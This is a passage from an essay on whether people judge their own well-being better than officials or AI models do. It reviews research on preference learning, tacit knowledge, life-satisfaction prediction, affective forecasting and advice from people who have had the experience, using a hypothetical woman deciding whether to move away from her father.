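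Adding 5 to both scores leaves every prediction the same, so the scores cannot show whether either option is good for her. The difference between them also depends on both how strongly a person prefers one option and how consistently they act on that preference. Someone with a mild preference who chooses carefully and someone with a strong preference who chooses carelessly may both pick A three times in four.

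### What written criteria miss

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much a trained model can learn beyond what written criteria capture. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields. Nobody made these judgements for the study. Referees had accepted papers, editors had put articles on a home page, and readers had voted for stories and jokes. The researchers then built three kinds of model to predict the same judgements:

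- The first used only computer programs, which checked such things as whether a piece of code passed its tests.
- The second added written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud. A language model scored each text against them.
- The third trained directly on the texts and the judgements, with the scores as extra information.

They scored each model by how often it ranked a successful text above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 0.5. For votes on short stories on the website Reddit, the second model reached 0.665 and the third 0.792. Programs and written criteria therefore accounted for 0.165 of the 0.292 that the third model gained over guessing, or 57 per cent. The remaining 43 per cent is the gap. It varied by field:

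| Field | Share of predictable preference that programs and written criteria missed |
|---|---|
| Peer review and creative writing | 34–39% |
| Software | 8–28%, depending on the task |
| Mathematics | 8–26%, depending on the task |
| Humour (votes on jokes) | About 15% |
| Law and journalism | 15% or less |

To check whether missed criteria explained the gap, the researchers searched until new criteria added very little, and estimated how much the undiscovered ones could be worth. They also improved the wording, tried more capable judges and combined the scores in other ways, but none of this closed the gap. Part of it may still have little to do with taste. When they removed features that predict votes without reflecting quality, the third model's score for stories fell towards 0.73, which would roughly halve the gap on that task.

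The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. This fits Collins's view that some tacit knowledge belongs to groups. Spangher and colleagues claim only to have ruled out other explanations, not to have measured tacit knowledge. When two people examined texts with a large gap, they often mentioned clear writing, a twist or novelty, but found it hard to say more about what these qualities consisted of.

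The study is good evidence that a model can learn part of a shared taste that written criteria miss. But it concerns tastes in texts, and a story that thousands of readers enjoy is very different from a life that suits one person. The study also doesn't measure individual taste. Its equation for preference has terms for what programs can check, what people can put into words, the gap, and "noise & personal preference". If most readers prefer one story and Ruth prefers another because it reminds her of her mother, the study treats her vote as error.

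That is reasonable in a study of shared taste, but much of what a model of Ruth's good would have to capture is distinctive to her. A developer could fit a model to her choices alone, but most of the tasks in the study supplied thousands of examples, and Ruth has chosen between jobs perhaps three times. The model would have plenty of data on how she spends her evenings but hardly any on the job decision she faces.

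### Love and fear

Even a perfect record of Ruth's choices would leave out why she made them. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) compares such data to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can turn that into a distance only because physics explains how sound travels through water. Similarly, an algorithm records behaviour, and its designers need psychology to infer the mental state behind it. The paper calls this inference an inversion problem.

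They imagine a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner loves crisps and has kept the habit under control by buying only a few small bags. The pantry gradually replaces them with large ones, which he finishes. It gets better at predicting what he eats and never fails to order milk, but he now eats more crisps than he wants to and has mixed feelings about keeping the pantry.

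The problem can be worse when a choice has two possible motives that both seem respectable. Suppose Ruth visits her father three evenings in four, so that visiting scores 1.1 higher than staying at home. She may go because she loves his company or because she fears being thought a bad daughter.

| | Visiting from love | Visiting from fear |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoying his company | +1.5 | 0 |
| Relief from the fear | 0 | +1.5 |
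| The effort of going out | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Visiting compared with staying at home | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Data from another thousand evenings would make the 1.1 more precise but wouldn't show which column is right. The two columns support opposite advice about the job, because she would lose something good by moving if she goes out of love, but moving might free her if she goes out of fear.

It could help to have data from a time when nobody would blame Ruth for keeping away, such as a week when her sister stays with their father. If Ruth visits out of love, she should still go three evenings in four. If she visits out of fear of blame, that fear is gone for the week, so visiting scores 0.4 lower than staying at home and the formula gives a 0.40 probability that she visits. But a drop in her visits would reveal fear only if the sister's stay changed nothing else, and Ruth may find her sister tiring.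 The data can therefore distinguish love from fear only if someone first makes an assumption about Ruth's mind.

She might also be able to state her motive in a sentence if asked. Her motive would then not be tacit, and a conversation would reveal what years of records had not. A model that learns from behaviour doesn't depend on people's ability to explain themselves, but it can miss things they could easily have told it.

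Kleinberg and colleagues report a study of Facebook in which Black and white users' feeds ranked posts by friends of the other race lower than posts by friends of their own race, even after allowing for interest in the content. In a survey, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, which people use more deliberately, showed no such pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The feed probably showed this bias because it learned from quick, automatic clicks.

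This suggests that designers can sometimes solve an inversion problem by comparing hurried choices with careful ones. They still have to decide that the careful choices matter more. Rizzo and Whitman's objection applies, because a conflict between two choices does not show which one is the mistake, and people may give survey answers that sound good. In the Facebook case, though, few users would defend the bias once they knew about it.

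Models that learn from experts face the same difficulty. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift, and a model that learns to predict their diagnoses will also learn the ones they made when tired. Goldberg's formulas averaged out clinicians' random inconsistencies, but averaging does not reliably remove the effects of tiredness, which pushes judgements in a particular direction or makes them worse at particular times. If Ruth makes most of her decisions at ten at night, when she is tired, a model trained on them would mostly learn how she chooses when tired.

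### Outcomes that nobody has recorded

Machine learning has also revived the dispute over central planning. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that large amounts of data would make a planned economy more workable. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), Sunstein thinks algorithms often judge better than people, for example in predicting which defendants will commit crimes on bail, because they are less biased and less erratic. But he argues that, like Hayek's planners, they do badly when the data they need do not exist. His examples include predicting whether two people will fall in love, whether a song will become a hit and when a revolution will begin.

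An experiment by Matthew Salganik and colleagues shows how this can happen. They let people in eight separate groups download unknown songs and see how often others in their group had downloaded each one. Some songs did well in one group and poorly in another. Success depended partly on who happened to download a song first, so no one could have predicted it exactly from information about the song alone.

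Ruth's move is similar. Whether she is happy in the other city may depend on whether the woman at the next desk invites her to a choir in the first month. Nobody has made that invitation, so no record of it exists. A model could usefully estimate how often newcomers make friends within a year, but it could not predict whether Ruth will.

Ruth has no record of the invitation either, so this objection does not show that she knows her future better than a model does. It counts against anyone, including Ruth, who tries to decide in advance how she should live. As with Mill's experiments of living, her advantage comes after the move, when she feels the loneliness or pleasure directly and a model has only the traces it leaves in her messages and spending. A model that received new data every day would still come closer to her knowledge than one trained once on old records.

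### Whether a machine can have tacit knowledge

A successful prediction need not come from knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses well but was relying on a watermark found on all the horse pictures in its data. Similarly, a model of Ruth might predict her mood from her Friday calls to a friend without picking up her need for company. It might then fail as soon as she moved and began to see people in other ways.

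Budding proposes a test that distinguishes these cases, based on work by the philosopher Martin Davies. On his account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains no explicit statement of the rule but a single internal structure produces all the behaviour the rule describes. A system that has memorised examples has a separate structure for each one. The two systems may give identical answers, so the test is to change the internal structure and see which answers change. Changing a common structure should alter all the related answers and leave unrelated ones alone.

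Meng and colleagues did something like this in 2022 with GPT-J, an early language model. They altered weights that seemed to store a fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. The model then usually gave the new answer to reworded questions too, and mostly left other facts unchanged. Budding thinks this is preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. She acknowledges that the edits did not always carry over where they should have, and that other researchers found edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the method may not have found where the fact was stored. She sets aside whether such a structure counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

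The test could be applied to a model of Ruth by changing one of its structures. If this altered the model's predictions about her weekends, her choice of flat and her liking for a job, the model would have captured something general about her need for company. If it altered only the prediction about her Friday call, the model would have captured a habit. But passing the test would not solve the inversion problem, because the model could still have a single structure for "visits her father" that did not distinguish love from fear.

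Collins and Thorne are more doubtful about machines. They argue, according to Chuma and colleagues, that scientists rely on collective tacit knowledge to decide which papers to take seriously. Small groups of experts form this knowledge largely by talking to one another, so language models, which learn from text, cannot currently acquire it. Collins and Thorne attribute much of these models' apparent progress to people writing down more of their discussions, and conclude that the intelligence lies with the people.

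The two positions are compatible, since Budding's example is a fact that appears in many texts, while Collins and Thorne are concerned with what people rarely write. Spangher and colleagues give some reason to think that models can learn some group knowledge, because their trained models picked up part of what communities value from texts those communities had rewarded. But their method cannot detect anything the trained models also missed, so it does not show how much group knowledge the models still lack.

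The expectations that people in Ruth's town have of a daughter are more like the scientists' private talk than the location of the Eiffel Tower, because neighbours convey them by a pause or a raised eyebrow, and hardly any of that is recorded. Listening devices in every kitchen could collect more of it, which would weaken the claim that machines cannot acquire such knowledge. But the neighbours would have good reason to refuse the devices, and they would probably talk differently if they knew the devices were there.

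### Choice engines and philosophy tutors

Sunstein and the behavioural economist Lucia Reisch have proposed AI "choice engines" that would recommend options to suit each person. Such an engine might have data on how far Ruth drives and how much she can spend, show her what each car would cost over its life, and leave the decision to her. It would partly answer Rizzo and Whitman's complaint that a single policy treats everyone alike. Sunstein also warns that choice engines could serve the interests of whoever runs them, and could copy human biases or have new ones.

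One of Koralus's (2025) objections to using AI to steer people, in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, concerns who controls the AI. Research on warning labels for sugary drinks found that people with poor self-control hardly respond to them, while people with good self-control respond more and dislike them. An AI could show the labels only to people with poor self-control. But Koralus doubts that anyone would buy an assistant that displayed unpleasant warnings, so he thinks such a scheme makes sense only if someone other than the user controls the assistant. The finding also suggests that personalising the labels would spare people with good self-control but do little for those with poor self-control.

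He also thinks personalised steering would be hard to criticise in public. People can argue about a label they all see, but they may never learn what prompts others were given. And an assistant built on one model of how the world works may stop people from learning that the world has changed. For example, workers could sensibly accept whatever pension scheme they got when final-salary pensions were common, but that habit became risky when employers withdrew them.

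This last objection is strongest against a system that serves a whole country, because one mistaken assumption would affect everyone. It is weaker against many competing assistants that users can inspect and replace, which is close to what Koralus recommends.

Koralus wants AI to work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions about a subject but leaves the student free to answer them differently from the tutor. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning, which people reach when their judgement would survive any relevant question somebody might raise. He adds that communities develop a shared sense of which questions matter, and that assistants should draw on it. For example, people who have looked after a sick parent from a distance would know to ask Ruth who will go with her father to the hospital at short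 notice.

This approach has an advantage over learning from Ruth's behaviour, because an assistant could ask her whether she would visit as often if nobody else knew. Her answer might show whether she visits out of love or fear, which the record of her visits could not. She may find the question hard, or deceive herself, but she would also learn something from trying to answer it.

Asking questions also has drawbacks. Koralus admits that a tutor's opinions influence which questions come up, so an assistant could steer Ruth while appearing only to ask. If she has no settled view of how much her career matters, the order of the questions might help form one. Putting things into words can also interfere with tacit skill. Chuma and colleagues cite research showing that people are worse at recognising a face after they have described it, although deliberation helps them spot a logical inconsistency.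 A series of questions might therefore help Ruth notice that her plans conflict, but make her worse at hearing on the telephone that her father is having a bad day.

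## How far the sources of well-being differ from person to person

Ruth has made too few job choices for anyone to learn much from them, so predicting whether the move would suit her means relying mostly on what happened to other people. How well that works depends on how alike people are. If health, company, money and interesting work improve nearly every life, in roughly the same proportions, an official who knows this knows most of what matters. Ruth's local knowledge would only add details, such as how far away her father lives. But if some people thrive on what makes others miserable, general knowledge is much less useful, and the official would have to learn about each person separately.

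### What surveys can predict

Researchers who study life satisfaction mostly agree that it goes with good health, a job, close relationships and certain personality traits. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) tested how well such knowledge predicts a person's life satisfaction, using answers from more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2010 and 2018. They fitted each model to 80 per cent of a sample and tested its predictions against the ratings of the other 20 per cent.

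They first gave the models a short list of facts that most studies use, such as age, income, health, marital status and employment. They then added almost everything else in the surveys, about 450 items in Germany and the UK and 67 in the US, but left out mental health and anything that directly measured well-being. The table shows the share of variance each model accounted for.

| | Short list, simple model | Short list, flexible model | Long list, simple model | Long list, flexible model |
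|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10% | 13% | 28% | 32% |
| United Kingdom | 13% | 13% | 22% | 24% |
| United States | 12% | 14% | 27% | 28% |

The simple model is a linear regression, which adds up a fixed contribution from each fact. The flexible model combines many small decision trees, so it can allow for cases where income stops mattering above some level or where one fact changes the effect of another. Adding more facts about people roughly doubled the variance explained, while using the flexible model never added more than 3.4 percentage points.

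The trees predicted only slightly better than linear regression, so any large differences in what people need probably don't follow the characteristics that surveys record. Suppose company greatly benefited sociable people and no one else. A linear regression would estimate the same average benefit for everyone, but the trees could treat the two groups separately and would predict better.

Health and personal relationships were among the strongest predictors in all three countries. Money stood out only in the US at first, but this difference largely disappeared when Oparina and colleagues used the similar short lists. Some of the strongest predictors in Germany and the UK were traits such as worrying a lot, which may be part of feeling bad rather than a source of it. A few predictors may also predict well-being almost as well as many. In *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being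 across cultures using machine learning*, a model with 37 predictors accounted for 33.6 per cent of the variance in students' life satisfaction, and one with the best five accounted for 31.2 per cent.

Oparina and colleagues think that current survey data can explain at most about 30 per cent of the variation in reported well-being, which would cut the typical prediction error from 2 points to about 1.7. Some of the other 70 per cent is measurement error rather than personal difference. When people answer the same question twice, their answers correlate at only 0.59, so Oparina and colleagues take 59 per cent as the upper limit for any model. On that basis, 41 per cent of the variation comes from passing moods and other measurement error, and 29 per cent is stable but not predicted by the surveys.

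This 29 per cent could include facts nobody asked about, such as a cruel manager or Ruth's promise to her father. It could include the lasting effects of chance events, like who happened to sit at the next desk, and differences in how people use the scale, since one person's 7 may be another's 8. It could also include real differences in what is good for people. The study gives no way to tell how much each contributes.

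### Weighting the areas of life

Researchers have also looked for personal differences by asking people what matters to them. Suppose Ruth and a colleague both rate their satisfaction with work at 8 out of 10 and with family at 4. Without weights, both average 6. The colleague cares mostly about work, so he gives it a weight of 0.8 and family 0.2, and his score is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2. Ruth's weights are the reverse, so her score is 4.8. If people differ this much and can report what matters to them, weighted scores should predict their life satisfaction considerably better than unweighted ones.

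Rohrer and Schmukle (2018), in *Individual Importance Weighting of Domain Satisfaction Ratings does Not Increase Validity*, tested whether satisfaction with an area of life matters more to people who consider that area important. The study used data from 5,049 American adults, who rated ten areas of life for both satisfaction and importance. The unweighted satisfaction scores correlated with life satisfaction at 0.695. Weighting them by each person's own importance ratings raised the correlation only to 0.699, and weighting them by the average importance of each area gave 0.698. A regression in which an area could count for more among people who rated it more important predicted new cases no better than one in which it couldn't.

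*Individual differences in the relationship between domain satisfaction and happiness* (Tiefenbach and Kohlbacher, 2015) found that among 2,900 Japanese adults, the link between happiness and satisfaction with some areas of life varied with how important people said those areas were. Rohrer and Schmukle consider those estimates nearly impossible to interpret, because the areas included purpose in life, which is more like a result of living well than a source of it.

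The American result has several possible explanations other than that much the same things matter to everyone. One is that the importance ratings hardly varied. About 72 per cent of people called family life "extremely important", and fewer than one in 200 chose either of the two lowest answers. On the study's scale, "extremely important" counts as 4 and "very important" as 3. If Ruth gave family a 4 and work a 3, her weighted score would be (4 × 4 + 3 × 8) / 7, or 5.7, and her colleague's would be 6.3 if he did the reverse. Both are so close to the unweighted average of 6 that weighting could not have helped much. Ratings varied most for religious faith, the only area where stated importance clearly had the expected effect.

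Satisfaction ratings may also already reflect importance. Wu (2008), in *Can we weight satisfaction score with importance ranks across life domains?*, studied 167 students and found that the gap between what they had and what they wanted was more closely tied to their satisfaction when what they wanted was important to them. A man who cares little about his job might rate his satisfaction with a dull one at 7 because the dullness doesn't bother him. Multiplying his rating by importance would then count importance twice, so weighting could fail even if people differed greatly in what they cared about.

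Another explanation is that people misreport what matters to them. Replication Index's *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2019) suggests that people may not know what is important to them, and that researchers would learn more from how overall satisfaction varies with satisfaction in each area. This would be a problem for the view that Ruth can state her weights, but not for the view that her weights are tacit, since she might live by one set and report another.

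The scores may also measure something other than the sources of satisfaction. Prati (2025), in *The Relationship Between Global and Domain‐Specific Evaluations of Life Satisfaction*, analysed a Swiss survey of 25,181 people and found that satisfaction with areas such as health and work predicted later life satisfaction, and that life satisfaction also predicted later satisfaction with those areas. A cheerful woman may rate her job highly because she is cheerful. To that extent, however the scores are weighted, her job rating is a result of her satisfaction with life rather than a cause of it.

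Rohrer and Schmukle's study is therefore good evidence against using stated importance to weight people's answers, but poor evidence that people are alike.

### Following each person over time

If people can't report their weights accurately, researchers can try to infer them from repeated observations. In *The Effects of Satisfaction With Different Domains of Life*, Rohrer, Seifert and colleagues (2024) collected up to 15 diary entries from each of 439 people, who rated 14 areas of life and their life as a whole. On average, a one-point rise in satisfaction with how they spent their leisure time went with a 0.19-point rise in life satisfaction, the largest effect of any area. But for most areas, the effect's standard deviation across people was about as large as its average, and for some it was larger. If the effect of leisure has a standard deviation of 0.19 and follows a bell curve, about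 a sixth of people gain nothing from it or are worse off, and another sixth gain more than twice the average.

This is the best evidence that the sources of satisfaction differ from person to person, but we can learn little from it about any particular person. The estimates for individuals had a reliability of about 0.30, so roughly 70 per cent of the variation among them was noise. Stated importance, age, sex and personality did not convincingly explain who benefited from what, perhaps because of that noise. If doubling the number of entries halves the noise, a reliability of 0.8 would require about nine times as many entries, or around 130 per person, and people might change while writing them.

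Longer studies face the same difficulty. In *Towards a personalised happiness approach to capturing change in satisfaction*, Beck and colleagues analysed data on 40,074 people in five countries, some of them followed for 33 years. Influence between areas of life and overall satisfaction ran mainly in one direction for 41 to 51 per cent of these people, and mainly in both directions for only 19 to 26 per cent. The two-way influence that Prati found in the Swiss population may therefore describe only a minority of individuals. However, Beck and colleagues warn that individual patterns are hard to distinguish from random error.

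Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, studied a single activity more closely. They asked 63 people aged 14 and 15, six times a day for a week, how happy they felt and whether they had used social media in the past hour. On average, using social media made no significant difference to how happy they felt. But after passive use, such as viewing other people's posts, 46 per cent of the adolescents felt better, 10 per cent felt worse and 44 per cent felt no different. An average can hide opposite effects like these, just as it can hide that some people are too impatient and others too patient.

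The three shares are less exact than they look. Beyens and colleagues counted an adolescent as feeling better or worse if the correlation between use and mood was stronger than 0.1 in either direction. Each adolescent supplied only about 34 reports, so a simple correlation would pass that threshold by chance more than half the time even if social media had no effect. They used a statistical model that makes some allowance for chance and found more variation than chance would explain, so some of the differences are probably real. But they found no such variation for active use, such as sending messages. The adolescents may also have looked at their phones when they were already relaxed. *Social media use as a coping mechanism during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that a later study found a similar pattern with less benefit.

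### Letting people name what matters

Most surveys cover the same areas of life for everyone, so they can miss areas that matter to only a few people. O'Boyle, McGee and colleagues (1992), in *Individual quality of life in patients undergoing hip replacement*, introduced a measure that avoids this, the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL). An interviewer asks people to name the five most important areas of their lives and to rate how each is going from 0 to 100. In the version that *Comparison of two instruments for measurement of quality of life* describes, people then divide a pie chart among the five areas to show how much each matters. The overall score is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its area's share of the pie.

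Hamidou, Baumstarck and colleagues used SEIQoL with 205 patients in Marseille and their caregivers (*Domains of quality of life freely expressed by cancer patients*, 2017). The table gives some of the patients' answers. Each weight is the average among patients who named that area, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Area | Patients who named it | Weight out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 90% | 41 (18) |
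| Health | 63% | 35 (16) |
| Leisure | 62% | 16 (12) |
| Social life | 48% | 18 (10) |
| Work | 27% | 14 (10) |
| Money | 20% | 12 (7) |
| Love life | 16% | 32 (14) |
| Autonomy | 10% | 21 (13) |

Most patients named family when they were free to name anything, and the five most common answers were the same for patients and their carers. But the weights differed widely from person to person. Two patients who both named family could easily have given it weights of 23 and 59. Few people named their love life, but those who did gave it nearly a third of the total weight, so a standard list that left it out would have missed something that mattered a great deal to them.

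The broad headings also make people look more alike than they are. A psychologist sorted the patients' own words into them, and "family" would cover both a man's pride in his grandchildren and Ruth's worry about her father. Interviewers also offered a list of suggestions to anyone who could not think of five areas.

What people name also depends partly on their situation. Autonomy was among the most important areas for people with Parkinson's disease in *A comparative analysis of health-related and individual quality of life*, but only a tenth of the cancer patients mentioned it. In *Concordance between the schedule for the evaluation of individual quality of life*, a very small study of adults with a rare inherited bone disease, seven people named family at the first visit, one did three months later, and nobody did at the next three visits. They almost certainly still cared about their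 families, but they may have named whatever was on their minds that day, so a single interview can exaggerate how much people's ends differ.

### Ends and means

People can differ in what they want, in how much each thing matters to them, or only in how they get it. The evidence is strongest for the last kind of difference. Beyens and colleagues measured everyone by the same standard, how happy they felt, and found that the same activity may help one adolescent and harm another. This does not show that the two wanted different things. Ruth and her sister, for example, may both need company, but Ruth gets it from one long visit and her sister from a crowded pub.

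The large surveys can't separate ends from means, because health predicts life satisfaction whether people value it for itself or for what it lets them do. SEIQoL comes closer to asking about ends, but a patient who names work may value it for its interest or for the wages. People probably share most of their broad ends. People in poverty in six countries also agreed on nine dimensions of poverty. The weights people give these ends and the means they use to reach them vary more, though nobody has measured well how much they vary.

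General knowledge is therefore a good guide when an option is worse in one of the common respects and no better in the others. An official can know that chronic pain would be bad for Ruth without knowing anything particular about her. General knowledge is a much poorer guide when a choice trades one common good for another, as Ruth's does. In Rohrer and Schmukle's American data, a one-point rise in satisfaction with finances was associated with a rise of 0.18 in life satisfaction on a five-point scale. The figure was 0.17 for family, 0.08 for work and 0.03 for friends. Suppose the move would raise Ruth's satisfaction with her finances and work by a point each, and lower her satisfaction with family and friends by a point each. If the official treated these correlations as effects, which is generous, the predicted gain would be 0.06 points (0.26 − 0.20). If family mattered 50% more to Ruth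 than to the average American, the prediction would be a small loss, and the diary study suggests that differences of this size are common.

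## Do people judge their own good better than others do?

An official who relied on averages could easily be wrong about Ruth's move, but Ruth could be wrong about it too. One test of people's judgement compares what they expect to feel with what they later feel, and another compares their judgement with other people's. Both are needed, because Ruth might forecast her feelings badly and still do it better than anyone else. Mill's claim that people have the better means of knowledge could therefore be true even if many of their forecasts are bad.

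### Expected and actual feelings

Psychologists call predicting how a future event will make one feel "affective forecasting". People predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025). They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. These errors matter because, as Wilson and Gilbert (2005) point out, someone who overestimates how long a new car will please him might do better to spend the money on something else.

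In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) studied academics who hoped for tenure, a permanent post that American universities grant or refuse after some years. They wrote to the assistant professors in one college of the University of Texas, and to everyone the college had considered for tenure in the previous ten years. Thirty-three assistant professors predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be in general at various times after getting tenure or being refused it. Forty-seven people who had got tenure and 20 who had been refused it rated how happy they actually were.

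| | Predicted happiness | Actual happiness |
|---|---|---|
| With tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Without tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| With tenure, years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Without tenure, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make about a 2.5-point difference in the first five years. The actual difference was about half a point, which could have been due to chance. Their forecasts for the later period were roughly right.

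Only seven of the people without tenure had heard the decision within the past five years, so the actual figure for that group is very imprecise. The study also compared different people, and those who dreaded failure most may have worked hardest to avoid it. The people who failed may therefore have been the ones who minded least.

Gilbert and colleagues raised this second problem themselves, and addressed it by following the same people before and after the 1994 election for governor of Texas. They reached 25 voters a month after the vote. Supporters of the losing candidate had expected their happiness to be 4.07 by then, but it was 5.33. Supporters of the winner were about as happy as they had expected. In a survey of students, those who had never been through a romantic breakup expected their happiness to be 3.89 two months after one. Among students who had split up within the past two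 months, it was 5.42, no lower than among those who had never split up. Across the three studies, people considerably overestimated the lasting effect of bad events and hardly overestimated that of good ones.

Gilbert and colleagues think people fail to foresee how well they will make the best of a bad result. The losing voters had a higher opinion of the new governor a month later, before he had taken office, and they had not expected to change their minds. Another cause of wrong predictions is focalism, the tendency to think about one event and forget everything else that will be happening. When Ruth imagines leaving her father, she pictures him eating alone on Sunday, but not the deadlines, new colleagues and leaking tap that would occupy her for most of the week.

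### What people thought the question meant

In a typical study of this kind, researchers describe an event and ask people how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues suspected in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that people take the first question to mean how they will feel about the event. If so, people predict their feelings about the event but later report their general happiness.

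A study of 394 students before and after the 2008 American presidential election compared how happy they predicted they would be with how happy they later said they were. Some students later rated how happy they were in general, and their predictions had been too extreme, as in earlier studies. Others rated how happy they were that Barack Obama had won, and their predictions had been close. Predicted and reported happiness correlated at 0.89 when the later question mentioned the election and at only 0.30 when it did not.

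The figure of 0.89 makes the students look better at forecasting than they were because it combines both camps. Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 on a nine-point scale, while his opponent's supporters predicted about 3. Students could get fairly close just by knowing which side they were on, and nobody disputes that people can tell good news from bad.

The evidence that students misunderstood the question is stronger. In a second study, 75 per cent of those who had answered the "in general" question said they took it to mean how they would feel when thinking about the election. In a third, students predicted their happiness after an exam, and their predictions were less extreme when two extra questions made clear that "in general" meant their overall mood. For a disappointing grade, the average prediction rose from 4.33 to 5.14 on a nine-point scale.

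Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out or misclassified studies in their review, and that their experimental results could be explained in other ways. Levine, Lench and colleagues answered with a further experiment in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). People who had seen a summary of a news article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full article. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the article and rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who watched a neutral video for two minutes before rating their feelings averaged 2.93.

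Both sides accept that people overestimate how much single events will affect their general happiness, but they disagree about how much of the measured error comes from the wording of the questions. Ruth can probably tell how sad she would be whenever she thought of her father alone in his house. She is more likely to be wrong about how often she would think of it, and she needs to know both to judge how her life in the other city would go.

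A wrong forecast doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. If Ruth exaggerated the pleasures and pains of moving in the same proportion, she would still be right about which were greater. But the Texas studies suggest that people exaggerate bad outcomes more than good ones. Someone who does this will tend to turn down changes that would have been good for her.

### Letting a coin decide

The economist Steven Levitt found some evidence that people do turn down such changes. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2020) describes a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin for advice. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant leaving things as they were. In about a year, Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and 762 about moving. He surveyed people two and six months after their toss.

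Many of them did what the coin advised. After two months, people who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to have made a change than people who got tails. For important decisions, such as leaving a job, the difference was 11 points.

Levitt could not measure the benefit of a change by comparing people who made one with people who did not, because the two groups differed in age, income and probably much else. The coin gave him a fairer comparison, since only chance determined who got heads. His estimates imply that six months after an important decision, people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale. Only about 11 in 100 of them had changed something because of the coin. If those 11 account for the whole difference, they gained an average of about 0.24 / 0.112, or 2.15 points, with a margin of error from roughly 0.9 to 3.4 points. At two months the estimated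 gain was much smaller and could have been due to chance, and less important decisions showed no gain at either time.

People who are torn between two options should, on average, do equally well with either. Those who changed did better, so Levitt suggests that people are too cautious about major changes.

But his participants were unusual. Most came through *Freakonomics* podcasts, blogs and similar outlets, and all were willing to consult a coin about their lives. They made about 8,000 tosses on important questions, but the six-month analysis includes only 2,874 people, partly because the experiment ended before some were due for a second survey. People who had followed the coin's advice were also somewhat more likely to answer. Levitt used reports from participants' friends to check whether happy people who got heads were especially likely to reply, and found no sign of it. But he was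 comparing groups of only about 100 to 150 people, so he could have missed a moderate bias.

The calculation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the coin affected happiness only by leading people to make the change. A man whose coin came up for quitting might have used the threat of leaving to get a better deal from his employer, and he would count as having changed nothing. The study also provides very little evidence on Ruth's question. After two months the coin had made practically no difference to whether people moved house, and the six-month estimate for moving is too imprecise to be useful.

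Levitt's participants also predicted their own behaviour poorly. Of those who said they were certain to make a change but whose coin came up tails, fewer than half had made it two months later. Still, the study does not show that anyone else would have judged better, because a coin carries no information about the person who tosses it. At most, the study supports a general rule that people who have long hesitated over a change should lean towards making it.

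### A stranger's report

The case for listening to someone else is stronger when that person has already had the experience. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this with 25 undergraduate women who each went on a five-minute "speed date". Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date and afterwards rated how much she had. Some based their predictions on a profile of the man, with a photograph and facts such as his home town and hobbies. Others knew only how another woman had rated a date with him.

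The women who had only the other woman's rating made better predictions. Gilbert said in a talk that they were twice as accurate, according to The Dartmouth's *decision making process is often flawed prof says* (2009). A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to another student's evaluation of them, had a similar result. But both the participants and independent judges expected a description of the event to be more useful than another person's reaction to it.

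The first experiment had only 25 people, so it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the advantage. Some of that advantage may have come from learning how enjoyable such dates usually are. If most women rate most speed dates at about 7 out of 10, a woman who sees a 7 will predict well even if she learns little about this man from it. Comparing the accuracy of her prediction with that of the average rating for all the men would show how much the report about this man added.

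The result is evidence against people's ability to predict what they will enjoy. Each woman knew far more about her own taste in men than the stranger did, yet she could not use that knowledge and a profile to make a good forecast. The result is still consistent with the view that knowledge of what is good for people comes from experience. The useful information came from a woman who had met the man and noticed how she felt, and every prediction was tested against what the participant herself felt. An official who had only read the man's profile would not have had that advantage.

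The method works only where people react alike. Gilbert believes they mostly do, and told Harvard Magazine (*Pleasure by Proxy*, 2010) that two random people's rankings of all human experiences would overlap by 99 per cent. That figure was a guess. It is easier to believe that two people would agree on how to rank a weekend in Paris and a blow to the head than on how to rank two jobs, one with better pay and the other closer to family.

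Ruth should therefore ask one person who does the new job whether it is dull, since dull work bores most people. To learn what living four hours from a dying father is like, she would do better to ask several people who have done it, and to ask how close they were to their fathers. If their answers vary widely, she will know not to rely on any one of them or on her own first guess.

### Relatives and patients

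A stranger's advantage is having had the experience, whereas relatives know the person. Doctors often rely on that knowledge when a patient is too ill to speak, and ask a husband or daughter what the patient would want.

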